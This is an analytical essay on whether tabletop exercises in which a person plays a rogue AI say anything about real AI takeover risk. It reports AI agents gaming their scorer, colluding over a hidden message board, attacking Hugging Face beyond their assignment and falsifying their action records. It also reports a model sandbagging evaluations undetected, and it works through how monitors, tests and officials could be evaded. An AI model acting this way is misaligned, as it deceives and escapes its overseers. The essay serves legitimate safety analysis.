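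Blue also benefited from generous assumptions. By Van Riper's count, its ships fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than would have existed in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. He wrote that "absolutely no conclusions" should follow from the success of Blue's missile defence. His reasoning is again the circularity objection, since the designers supplied the interceptors and their success could not show that Blue would have had them.

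Later rulings went against Red more openly. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and instructed Red's forces directly. Blue could not assemble enough force to take four disputed islands, so the control group had Red's troops surrender on two of them. When Blue failed to find Red's commander, the staff scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him on 9 August. Some of this was for practical reasons, because live troops were waiting to practise their part and the exercise had other things to test. Restarting after an early upset is normal and sensible in training, as Naval Gazing argues, but the later rulings are then weak evidence of who would have won.

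Millennium Challenge had computer models, a ship-by-ship list of damage, and a process for vetting Red's weapons, yet people still disagree about whether Red's strike was physically possible. A four-hour exercise about superintelligence has only an umpire and perhaps some dice for deciding what a machine that nobody has seen could do.

### When rulings can be fair estimates

An umpire's rulings still have some value. Experts often estimate things they can't test, and an experienced security engineer's opinion of a proposed hack is better than a guess. Organisers can also separate judging moves from running the game by using a "white cell", which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as one or more participants whose only job is to adjudicate. In a matrix game, the umpire uses structured rules to weigh an action against the resources committed to it, which makes it harder to reward a move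 just because it is clever or dramatic.

Dice help by stopping the umpire from simply awarding a success to whichever side has the better story. In one version of Intelligence Rising, players rolled one die for each unit of research talent they put into a project, so even a strong team could fail. But someone still has to set the odds. If the umpire gives a hack an 80% chance of success when the true chance is 10%, rolling for it makes the error look impartial.

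If the umpire states the odds aloud and somebody writes them down, a sceptic can replace any figure and recalculate the result. Suppose the AI's victory required a hack that the umpire gave a 60% chance of success. If the sceptic gives it 10%, the whole plan becomes six times less likely, provided the odds of the other steps stay the same. The debrief can serve a similar purpose. After each of their early games, Avin and colleagues revealed whatever had been secret and asked the players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. An account of an AI player's win would be much easier to assess if it included a list of these disagreements.

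There is also evidence that role play can improve forecasts. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting what the parties to a conflict would decide. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the parties' position. Groups that acted out the roles against each other predicted the real decisions much more accurately. These results support taking seriously what the human players in an AI exercise decide to do, but they give no reason to think those players can tell whether a piece of software has an exploitable flaw.

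Umpires also err by granting too little. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played through their plan and lost several carriers in the game. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending the planners, and the Americans then sank the carriers in the actual battle. In AI exercises, the same reluctance could lead an umpire to refuse a move just because it sounds like science fiction. Players of Intelligence Rising often objected to futures in which a single company grew rich enough to dominate the world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought this might be realism or a failure of imagination. They had also made technical progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, partly to challenge players' assumptions, and five years later they found the faster rate surprisingly accurate.

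Strict rulings, unlike generous ones, don't weaken the lower-bound argument if the AI player still wins. Van Riper defends his strike in a similar way, arguing that Red did serious damage even though its weapons had to pass a demanding review and the control group had already forbidden many of its moves. Organisers who want a win to count as a minimum should therefore make the umpire strict, perhaps allowing only technical feats that some person or existing AI system has already accomplished. The games would be duller and the AI would lose more often, but its wins would be harder to dismiss.

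### Acting the plan out

A more radical remedy is to have players carry out their moves instead of just announcing them. One proposal on an online forum is for a team of experts to play a rogue AI at a real site and try to survive, gather resources and build a self-sustaining industry. They could use current AI systems and ordinary machines, earn money, buy parts online and salvage electronics. Volunteers could stand in for robots. The team could start with anything from an automated warehouse with its own data centre to a basement with a computer, some tools and a few hobbyist robots. The rules would exclude technologies that might not be possible, such as nanobots that silently kill everyone.

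One aim of the proposal is to learn what an AI would need at the start and how conspicuous it would be. The proposal describes this as an upper bound, which follows from the same reasoning as the lower bound on what the AI can do. If the team survives for a year on the contents of one basement, an AI that is at least as capable and has the same options needs no more than that.

This would test earning money and building things much better than a tabletop exercise, because the customers, suppliers and broken motors would be real. But some of the most important steps would still be announced rather than carried out. The team could hack only with the owner's permission, and the rules would simulate getting a laboratory to make a virus. A workshop that depended on volunteers would show what an AI could build if it had robots as dexterous as people, which is a large assumption. The team would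 also be weaker than the AI in some ways, since its members have to sleep and obey the law.

Building a self-sustaining industry could take years, so a full test seems unlikely. Individual steps would be much easier to test. A company could let the team attack its network without warning its own security staff, so the team would have to carry out the hack against people who were really trying to stop it. Or five teams could each try to earn enough online in a month to keep a set of rented computers running. If four succeeded, an umpire ruling on that step in a later exercise could start from that success rate, which would come from a small sample but not from the umpire's own guess.

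## What the player knows and is free to do

The person playing the AI usually sits in the same room as the people they are trying to beat. Adler sat across the table from the people playing the President and the Chief of Staff, and he knew before play began that AI abilities would grow at the pace set out in *AI 2027*. He could also plan without anyone reading his reasoning. A real AI might have neither the information nor the privacy. If a player's win depended on either one, the knowledge premise or the options premise fails, and a superintelligence could not simply copy the winning plan.

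### What a real AI could find out

Much of what a player knows doesn't weaken the argument, because a superintelligence could work it out. Suppose the AI player delays a shutdown by warning of a stock market crash, knowing that the President's character hates bad economic news. A real AI could learn the same thing about a real president from speeches, interviews and past decisions, probably in more detail. The argument would be weaker if the player relied on knowing that the colleague playing the President avoids arguments, because a real AI would not be dealing with that colleague.

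Some other facts can't be worked out by thought alone. If the President and the Chief of Staff agree across the table to cut the power next round, the AI player may overhear them. A real AI would need some way to listen, such as a compromised phone or a role as the President's adviser. The adviser's role is plausible, since Kwa concluded from his second game that once AIs are capable enough, everyone who matters strategically will need AI advisers. A real AI in that role might hear more than any player does, but the AI player should have to gain the role in the game before using what it would hear there.

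Players know some things that no one knows in the real world. The AI player can see from the schedule of AI progress that it will benefit from waiting, but no one has written such a schedule for the real future. Players also know when the game will end, so they can spend everything in the last round because nothing happens afterwards.

| What the AI player may know | Could a real AI know it? | Threat to the lower bound |
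|---|---|---|
| How the officials in the game tend to behave | Yes, largely by inference | Little |
| What the officials are planning in private | Only with access to them or their devices | Yes, until the AI has that access |
| The temperament of the people playing the officials | No, other people hold those offices | Yes |
| How fast AI will improve in later rounds | No, only a forecast exists | Yes |
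| Which moves the umpire tends to allow | No, the world has no umpire | Yes |
| When the game ends | No, the world has no last round | Yes |

A reader made a similar distinction in the comments on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, an essay by the blogger titotal. The reader wrote that an intelligence can work only with information that it has, and only with information that exists. Information about the location of every military bunker and nuclear submarine exists, but it may be too well hidden to deduce. Another commenter gave the example of the weather a year from now, which even a far better forecaster would struggle to predict better than an ordinary person.

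Even facts that look easy to infer may be hard to infer. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* evaluated a wargame in which an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis. The system put coherent, realistic pressure on them, but it was poor at modelling leaders' psychology, friction inside institutions, and volatile personal decisions. This is only weak evidence against the knowledge premise, because the system was not superintelligent and was portraying Russia's leaders rather than predicting its opponents. But it does concern the kind of fact for which the premise is strongest.

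In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a large group of AI agents could exploit software flaws, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research studied what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within hours the agents found a general way to cheat on their tasks. They held back from using it because they had read the published paper about the test and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached each answer.

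METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they thought existed, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The public material they read had misled them, and the information they needed was inside OpenAI. A person playing the part of these agents in a tabletop game could have asked the umpire how the test was scored.

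A player who knows the umpire's habits can distort a result even if the umpire is right on average. Suppose the AI player has ten possible moves, each of which would really work half the time, but the umpire gives five of them a 70% chance and the other five a 30% chance. A player who picks at random still succeeds half the time, but one who has learned the umpire's habits picks only from the favoured five. A plan that needs three of those moves to work then has a 34% chance of success in the game and a 12.5% chance in reality. Regular players could easily learn these habits, since a few people often run many games, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues report of Intelligence Rising.

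Organisers can keep much of this knowledge from the AI player. They can put the player in another room, pass on only what the AI could plausibly read, and bring in an umpire the player has never met. They can also roll dice for the speed of AI progress, so nobody knows whether waiting will help.

### Planning in private

A player can spend three rounds planning a betrayal and leave no trace of it. Current AI systems do much of their reasoning in text, called a chain of thought, which developers can scan with other software for signs of trouble. If this monitoring works, a real AI cannot plan a betrayal undetected, as the player can.

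Longer plans are harder to hide. Suppose a monitor checks one page in ten of an AI's written reasoning, chosen at random, and a plan takes 20 incriminating pages. The monitor has a 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, chance of missing them all. If the AI could keep half of those pages out of its written reasoning, that chance would rise to about 35%.

OpenAI reported a change in this direction in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had made widely available. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed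 assigned sabotage unnoticed.

These findings make the AI player's privacy more realistic, but only for some moves. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. A plan for taking power from governments would presumably need a lot of reasoning. Most of the evidence also comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it is evidence of what Astra can do, which is what matters for the options premise, and much weaker evidence of what Astra would do unprompted. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

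Later systems may have more privacy. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which let a model do more of its work internally before it writes anything. Several AI safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning, though they were not necessarily alarmed by Astra itself. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, warned that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. If they do, a game in which the AI plans in complete privacy will match the world better than it does now.

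Readable reasoning also protects people only if someone reads it in time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down why they were joining in, but METR's investigators read those reasons weeks later. METR also found clear signs that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although every case it noticed was a small test. The July agents had less privacy than an AI player and still carried out a large attack. This supports the options premise, at least for a plan that takes only a few days.

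An exercise could easily include monitoring. The AI player would write each round's plans on cards, and another participant, playing the developer's monitor, would draw a few at random to read. If the AI player still won, that would show the plan could survive some inspection.

### One player and many copies

The AI player controls the whole AI, so he can count on it to follow his plan. A real AI might run as thousands of copies under different instructions, and its plan might fail unless they cooperated.

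In the discussion under Kwa's report, a reader objected that they expected thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, because an AI's goals come mostly from its instructions and the software around it, and less from its weights. A participant in the game replied that it did allow for this, but that computing power was very unevenly divided. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt, and made up 20% of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. There were thousands or millions of factions in principle, but the largest five controlled something like 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The participant therefore thought it reasonable to model one to four AI factions, plus many minor AIs that could cause trouble or give warnings but had little power.

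Access to the best AI also changed during the game. In one phase, the leading model was not public, and a single AI with nearly half of the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another phase, the public had frontier AIs. The public's AIs made little difference to the outcome, though a participant thought they might have mattered if there had been a pause.

This is more careful than giving the AI one character with one aim, and the AI player often had AIs with different system prompts come into conflict. But one person decided what all of these AIs did. Such a player knows what each faction intends and can settle any dispute that threatens the larger plan, whereas real factions would have to bargain without knowing whether the others were honest. The AI Futures Project has itself explored competition between AIs in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a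 scenario that begins with a four-way race in early 2027. An exercise could capture more of the problem by giving each major faction its own player and letting these players talk only through channels that the humans might intercept.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that copies with similar instructions can unite readily. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those (58%) joined the attack, though this percentage includes agents that were not active at the right time. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to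 help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.

However, these agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They were all working on the same kind of test, were trying to get past the same scorer, and were nearly all the same model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) named an internal OpenAI model as the main one involved and attributed about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 were the ones that had found and used the message board. The incident supports treating the AIs in one company's data centres as a single faction, but it is not evidence that they would cooperate with a rival company's AIs or with copies whose users had told them to resist.

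Even the agents in this group did not always act together. Some ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and set off an unwanted response. One agent was the first to propose a kind of risky experiment for the group's benefit, but withdrew when its own turn came because it judged the danger to its own task too great. According to the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. If a single copy that refused might also warn somebody, a takeover plan would be much more fragile than a cheating scheme.

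METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents reached some milestones that a lone agent probably could not have, but during the days METR studied, they never found the general method of fooling the scorer they were looking for. The evidence that the AI player is united in purpose is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is efficient.

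### Retraining between rounds

A player who starts the game wanting power will normally still want it in the last round, but a developer could retrain a real AI in the months that pass between rounds, or replace it with a successor that has other aims.

This changes the value of waiting. Suppose an AI could try to seize power now with a 30% chance of success, or wait one round and try with a 70% chance. The AI player waits, because the schedule guarantees that the character will be stronger. But suppose a real AI faces a 60% chance that its developer will retrain it before then and remove its ambition. Waiting gives it a 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% chance of success, so it does slightly better to act at once. Its best chance is then 30%, less than half the player's, and greater intelligence raises it only if the AI can strengthen its immediate attempt or avoid the retraining.

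Developers do make changes on this scale. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol because of improvements at several stages, from choosing training data to grading the model's behaviour. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. A rogue AI could fake good behaviour in such tests, which is partly why the loss of monitorability matters. But Sol could not have been sure that its successor would share its aims, whatever those were.

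Retraining can also work in the AI's favour. Kwa thought that a persuasive AI that followed its specification could become dangerous if the people it advised rewrote the specification to match the AI's values. The simplest way for the game to handle retraining is to reroll the AI's values each time the developer retrains it, and to let the player affect the roll only by influencing the people who do the training.

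### Making up for missing resources

The same problem arises with computing power and money. If the AI player wins with a third of the world's computers and a real AI would have a thousandth, the real AI cannot copy the plan. It might still win if its greater skill can make up for having fewer computers.

The July incident is evidence for both sides on how limited a real AI's options are. The agents reached other agents and outside systems that OpenAI had meant to keep from them, so a list of what an AI is permitted to do may badly understate what it can do. But each agent had a fixed budget for its task, and early on 12 July a large share of them, including the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. A person playing an AI rarely has to plan for such an interruption. METR suspects that some outside process ended the agents' runs, and it does not know whether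 they would otherwise have succeeded.

Chess offers a cleaner way to compare skill with resources, because the stronger player can start with pieces missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports a series of such games against Stockfish 14, a program far stronger than any human. titotal is an amateur with an international chess rating of roughly 1100, against an estimated 3549 for Stockfish. Those ratings imply that titotal would win about one in 1.3 million games on equal terms.

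With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won about 90% of games and lost the rest. With Stockfish missing two bishops, each side won two of four games, which is compatible with a true win rate of anywhere from about 7% to 93%. With Stockfish missing a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw and needed another 30 to get a win, for a win rate of about 2%. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, it won every game.

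How titotal won is as informative as the score. Under the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, each side starts with 39 points. Without its queen, Stockfish had 30. Trading off all the knights and bishops would leave 27 against 18, increasing the human's advantage from 30% to 50%, and with fewer pieces left the program would have fewer ways to set a trap. The extra rook helped much less than its five points suggest because a rook sits in the corner for most of the opening, and Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference by the time the rook could be used. Resources that humans cannot use in time may similarly be of little use against a rogue AI.

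titotal was answering the claim, which the essay attributes to the AI safety communicator Robert Miles, that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. The experiment does refute that as a general rule. The essay grants that it gives almost no idea how large an advantage humans would need over an AI, because secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the cleverer side outside chess. Against this, titotal points out that an AI caught early would depend on humans for electricity and would find it "somewhat hard to outthink a missile". In Kwa's second game, missiles did destroy data centres, and the AIs won anyway.

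Several commenters on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It looks for the best move against a perfect player, so it doesn't set traps for a weak one, and its developers didn't build it to play with missing pieces. A strong human who gives up a queen keeps the position complicated and waits for a blunder. One commenter called such experiments lower bounds because a program designed to exploit human mistakes should be able to give up more and still win.

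Later programs have confirmed this. Volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project have trained versions of a chess program specifically to play with missing pieces. In November 2025, one of these versions started 31 long games without one of its rooks, against players rated from 1900 to 2463, all far stronger than titotal. It won 18, drew eight and lost five, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The humans who won all scored at least 97% on an automatic measure of accuracy.

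Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the program played without its queen and its human opponent without only a knight. Strong players had three minutes each, plus one second per move. The program played more than 400 games against masters and grandmasters, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. Titotal's 90% at queen odds was therefore partly due to Stockfish being poorly suited to the task. But Xiong's win shows that a human can beat even the better program when its handicap is large enough.

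The limit depends heavily on how long the humans have to think. In fast games, playing without a rook, the specialised program beat grandmasters from the world's top 50 by 39 wins to nine, with 11 draws. In long games, Leela Chess Zero estimates that an international master rated about 2400, well below those grandmasters, could score evenly against it. The program played quickly in both settings, so the humans' extra thinking time accounts for most of the difference. The humans in an AI Futures exercise have half an hour to decide what a government would do over several months, so an AI player who beats them may have beaten people who had too little time to play their best.

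Other commenters thought chess was too unlike the world for any of these numbers to matter. One argued that a clever agent with few resources would hide, make allies and build up its strength in secret rather than start a war. This is a good objection to treating the missing queen as a model of a rogue AI's position, but the options premise still matters, because building strength in secret requires a place to hide and resources to use. If an AI player wins after starting with less than a real AI would have, the lower bound is safer. If the player started with more, the argument depends on an estimate of how much the extra skill is worth, and even in chess that estimate changed greatly within a few years.

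## Whether people would trust an AI as they trusted the player

A rogue AI, unlike a chess program, would probably need people to give it things, such as an account on a government network or a minister's attention, and people would consider its abilities when deciding whether to help. The response premise is that they would react to the real AI as the other players reacted to the person playing it. This premise can be false even if the real AI has every option, fact and skill that the player had.

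The copying proof relies on the assumption that a plan has the same chance of success whoever carries it out. But if the plan begins with asking a minister for access, the minister's answer may depend on who asks. A superintelligence could send the AI player's request word for word and still get a refusal, because the minister knows the sender is a superintelligence.

### How a known advantage can do harm

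The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", and that intelligence, skill in debate, money and military power do not always help a negotiator. For example, a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an opponent too unintelligent to understand it. A government that cannot collect its own taxes may get help that others would refuse if it could collect them.

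Schelling (1980) describes a case closer to the rogue AI in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but they may find no way to make the promise binding. The prisoner's ability to inform then hurts him, because the kidnapper could more easily release someone who had seen nothing.

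Having more information can also leave someone worse off. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be genuine or fake. Its owner values it at £100 if it is genuine and at nothing if it is fake, and a collector values it at £20 more than she does in either case. If neither knows which it is, the painting is worth £50 on average to the owner and £70 to the collector, so they can trade at £60 and each expect to gain £10. Now suppose an expert privately tells the owner the truth, and the collector hears that she has had the painting examined. At £60 she would sell only a fake, so the collector will not offer more than £20. She then keeps a genuine painting and might sell a fake for £10, so her expected gain falls from £10 to £5.

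Game theorists have studied many such cases. They usually compare equilibria, which are sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, call it well known that players may prefer to give up relevant information to get a higher equilibrium payoff. They credit the point to Kamien, Tauman and Zamir's *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990). *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives general theorems on when a player gains by having less information, and on when every player would gain if all of them had less.

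Neyman argued in 1991 that the harm comes from what the other players know. In the painting example, the owner received a report and the collector heard about it. If he had not heard, he would still have paid £60. The owner would have kept a genuine painting and sold a fake, for an expected gain of £30, three times what she could expect without the report. Neyman places both situations inside one larger game, so that comparing them does not change the game the other players think they are playing. He proves that if only one player becomes better informed, that player cannot be worse off at equilibrium.

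These results concern knowledge, but the worry about a superintelligence is mostly about what it can do. *Ability and knowledge* (Gossner, 2010) connects the two. A better-informed player has more strategies, because the player can make each choice depend on more facts. Gossner also proves the converse, that whenever one game gives some players more strategies than another does, we can describe the difference as those players having more information, so harmful information and harmful abilities are formally the same problem.

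People seem to understand this in practice. *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants saw two games, one of which they would play. Each participant could learn which game it was at no cost, and the partner was told of this choice before play began. Participants recognised that staying ignorant could make the partner more cooperative, and how often they did so fitted the predictions for rational players. A laboratory game is very different from a ministry, but the participants were responding to what the other side is known to know, which is what matters here.

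### An official decides whether to grant access

The same reasoning applies to an AI that asks an official for access to a government network. If the official refuses, both get 0. If the official grants access to an agent that cannot betray anyone, they work together and each gets 2. An agent that can betray the official does so, because it gets 3 that way, and the official loses 5.

| | Official refuses | Official grants access |
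|---|---|---|
| Agent unable to betray | Agent 0, official 0 | Agent 2, official 2 |
| Agent able to betray | Agent 0, official 0 | Agent 3, official −5 |

If the official knows which agent is asking, the official gives access only to the weaker one. The more capable agent gets 0 instead of 2, even though it could do everything the weaker one does. It would rather cooperate honestly than be refused, but it can't credibly promise to cooperate, because the official can see that it will gain more by betrayal once it has access.

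Now suppose the official cannot tell the agents apart and thinks there is a probability q that the one it faces is able to betray. Granting access is worth 2(1 − q) − 5q to the official, which is at least 0 when q is at most 2/7, or about 29%. If q is below 2/7, both agents get access, and the one able to betray gets 3 while the other gets 2; if q is above 2/7, both get 0. As in Neyman's proof, extra ability never hurts an agent if it leaves the official's beliefs unchanged.

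The payoffs in the table include the rewards of honest work, whereas the lower-bound argument is about the chance of a takeover. Neither the AI player nor the real AI can win by betrayal without an opportunity to betray, so the comparison depends on how suspicious people are of each. Suppose the person playing the official puts the chance of betrayal at 20% and grants access, which the AI player then uses to win. If a real official puts it at 40% and refuses, the same plan fails at the first step, however good the AI would have been at the later ones.

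The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the official would lose 98 from a betrayal instead of 5, the official should refuse at any suspicion above 2%. Competition raises the threshold. If the loss from betrayal is 5, but the official would lose 3 by refusing and falling behind a rival country that uses its own AI, granting access is the better choice up to a suspicion of 5/7, or about 71%. An American government that will not slow down, like the one in Kwa's second game, might therefore knowingly give power to an AI that it thinks will probably betray it. This is one of the better reasons to think the response premise could hold even for an AI that people fear.

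Enforceable promises would help the AI as well as the official. Schelling points out that a corporation's "right" to be sued is a power to make promises, because nobody would lend to a company they could not sue. An AI that owns nothing and cannot be sued lacks this power. Schelling also suggests building trust in small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. If the official splits the access into ten equal parts, an AI that betrays the official on one part gains only 0.1 more than it would by being honest, and loses 0.2 for each later part it would have received. An AI that expects several more parts does better to stay honest. But this works only if the damage also comes in small parts. If the AI can take over once it has six of the ten, a patient rogue AI would also behave well on the first five.

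### Open conflict

Being known to be powerful does an AI no harm in a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that extra information cannot lower a player's equilibrium payoff in such games. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, find that information can help both players, only the player who receives it, or only the player who does not, and that it can also hurt both. They describe zero-sum games as the only class in which these surprises do not occur, and even then only under certain conditions.

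The reason is a version of the copying proof that allows for hostile opponents. In a zero-sum contest, what the AI can secure is

max over the AI's plans of (min over the humans' replies of the AI's chance of success)

Taking the inner minimum means assuming that the humans already choose the reply that is worst for the AI. If the AI gains an extra ability, its old plans are still available, and the worst reply to each of them is as bad as before. The maximum therefore cannot fall, even if the humans know about the new ability. This proof does not cover the access example, because the official wants something from the AI. An official who cared only about preventing betrayal would have refused both agents from the start.

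So the response premise matters most early in a takeover plan, while the AI still depends on cooperation. Once humans are unplugging servers around the world, as they did in the Washington exercise, they have little trust left to withdraw. Even then, the proof covers only what the AI could secure against the best possible resistance. Humans who knew they faced a superintelligence might resist harder than the players did.

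### Whether the AI could hide what it can do

If the AI can conceal its ability, the official cannot react to it, and this objection to the lower bound no longer applies. But general ability seems hard to conceal, because companies advertise what their models can do. Officials would also judge an AI partly by what similar AIs have done. After an incident such as the July attack on Hugging Face, even an AI that took no part in it may look more dangerous.

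Intentions may be easier to hide than abilities, so a superintelligence that could not appear weak might still appear loyal. People give accountants access to their money, knowing it could be stolen, because they think their own accountant won't steal it. If people judged an AI the same way, q in the access example would be the chance that the agent is both able and willing to betray them.

An official would presumably want to test it first. Suppose the official thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI would betray, and so would refuse it access. A test catches 80% of treacherous AIs and never raises a false alarm. The chance that an AI which passes is treacherous is

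0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) = 0.12

This is well below 29%, so the official grants access. The official therefore lets in one in five treacherous AIs, but would have let in none without the test. An official who began with a suspicion of 20% would have let in all of them without the test, so for that official the same test only reduces the number of treacherous AIs let in.

Suppose treacherous AIs then learn to recognise the test, so that it catches only 20% of them. The chance that an AI which passes is treacherous rises to about 35%. An official who knows this goes back to refusing, but one who still believes the old catch rate lets in four out of five treacherous AIs. The AI's success therefore depends on the official overrating the test. GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence that AI systems can weaken tests in this way, because it could underperform on evaluations undetected when OpenAI's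 testers pushed it to. But OpenAI published that finding, so an attentive official could allow for it.

Running many copies of an AI makes a plan harder to keep secret. If each of a thousand copies independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the plan away, the probability that at least one does is 63%. The secret needs to last only until the AI has the access it wants, but that could take months, whereas an AI player has to deceive the table for only an afternoon.

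### Trust at the table

Players may trust the AI too easily. The person playing the AI is a colleague, perhaps a friend, and refusing every request would make the game dull. More importantly, the person playing the official doesn't really lose anything if the AI betrays them, because the −5 in the table applies only to their character. A player who is curious about what will happen next may grant access at almost any level of suspicion, while a real official who did the same could lose their career or their country.

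Players may also be too suspicious, because they know the game is about AI takeover. The gatekeepers in the AI-box games are an extreme case, since they knew what they were there to prevent. The AI Futures games leave more doubt by drawing the AI's goals from a range that includes harmless ones. But players who believe that half of the possible draws are hostile should start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the AI is hostile, while a real official who has used AI systems for years without trouble might start at 5%. An AI player who wins access from suspicious players has done something harder than the real AI would need to do, so the lower bound is safer in this respect.

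Which error is larger probably varies from move to move. A player who knows the theme of the game will be wary if the AI asks for control of the missile forces, but may accept a colleague's assurance that a software update is routine. Organisers could easily measure some of this. Before each decision about access, the players could privately write down how likely they think betrayal is, and serving officials could later read the same briefing and give their own estimates. If the players said 10% and the officials say 15%, both estimates are below the 29% threshold and the players' decision is a fair guide, at least if the officials weigh the stakes as in the example. The players' decision is not a fair guide if the officials say 60%.

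The organisers could also bind the AI player to honesty in half of the games without telling anyone else. The other players would then have good reason both to cooperate and to be careful. Paying them according to how well their characters' countries fare would give them something to lose, though much less than in real life.

### How persuasive real AI systems are

An AI might still persuade people who distrust it. Kwa thought that an AI could win the game through persuasion even before it was superhuman at persuading people, but he was "not sure AIs will be as persuasive in real life". He also thought that good tests of persuasion were lacking because environments for them are hard to build.

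*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI systems compare with skilled human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a stance on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the stance again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

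The researchers tried hard to give the humans a chance. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
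|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an individual estimate above the AI's average. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

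These results are a good answer to the suspicion that real AI systems would be less persuasive than the person playing one, at least in text. They are a weaker answer to Kwa, who was comparing real AIs with the ones that players portrayed, because an umpire can make a portrayed AI as persuasive as the story requires. Among participants who initially opposed the stance they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, against 24% to 34% for the human groups. Most opponents therefore still did not support it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

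The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. A person who plays the AI in an exercise and talks across a table has much the same limits, so the other players have faced something closer to the restricted AI than to the unrestricted one. But officials could impose such limits themselves, for instance by accepting only one page a day from the AI. That rule might remove much of its advantage without anyone having to see through its arguments. Seeing through them would be difficult, because participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

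Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Their experiments are therefore a fair model of an AI that approaches people under a false identity, but a much poorer one of an official who knows they are dealing with an AI. The researchers cite earlier work that did not find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive, which is some evidence that people don't discount an argument just because a machine wrote it. But such a label identifies the writer without warning readers that it may be trying to take power from them, so in the terms of the access example it doesn't necessarily raise q. A closer test would warn half of the participants that their partner might be working against them, and let them lose real money if they trusted it wrongly.

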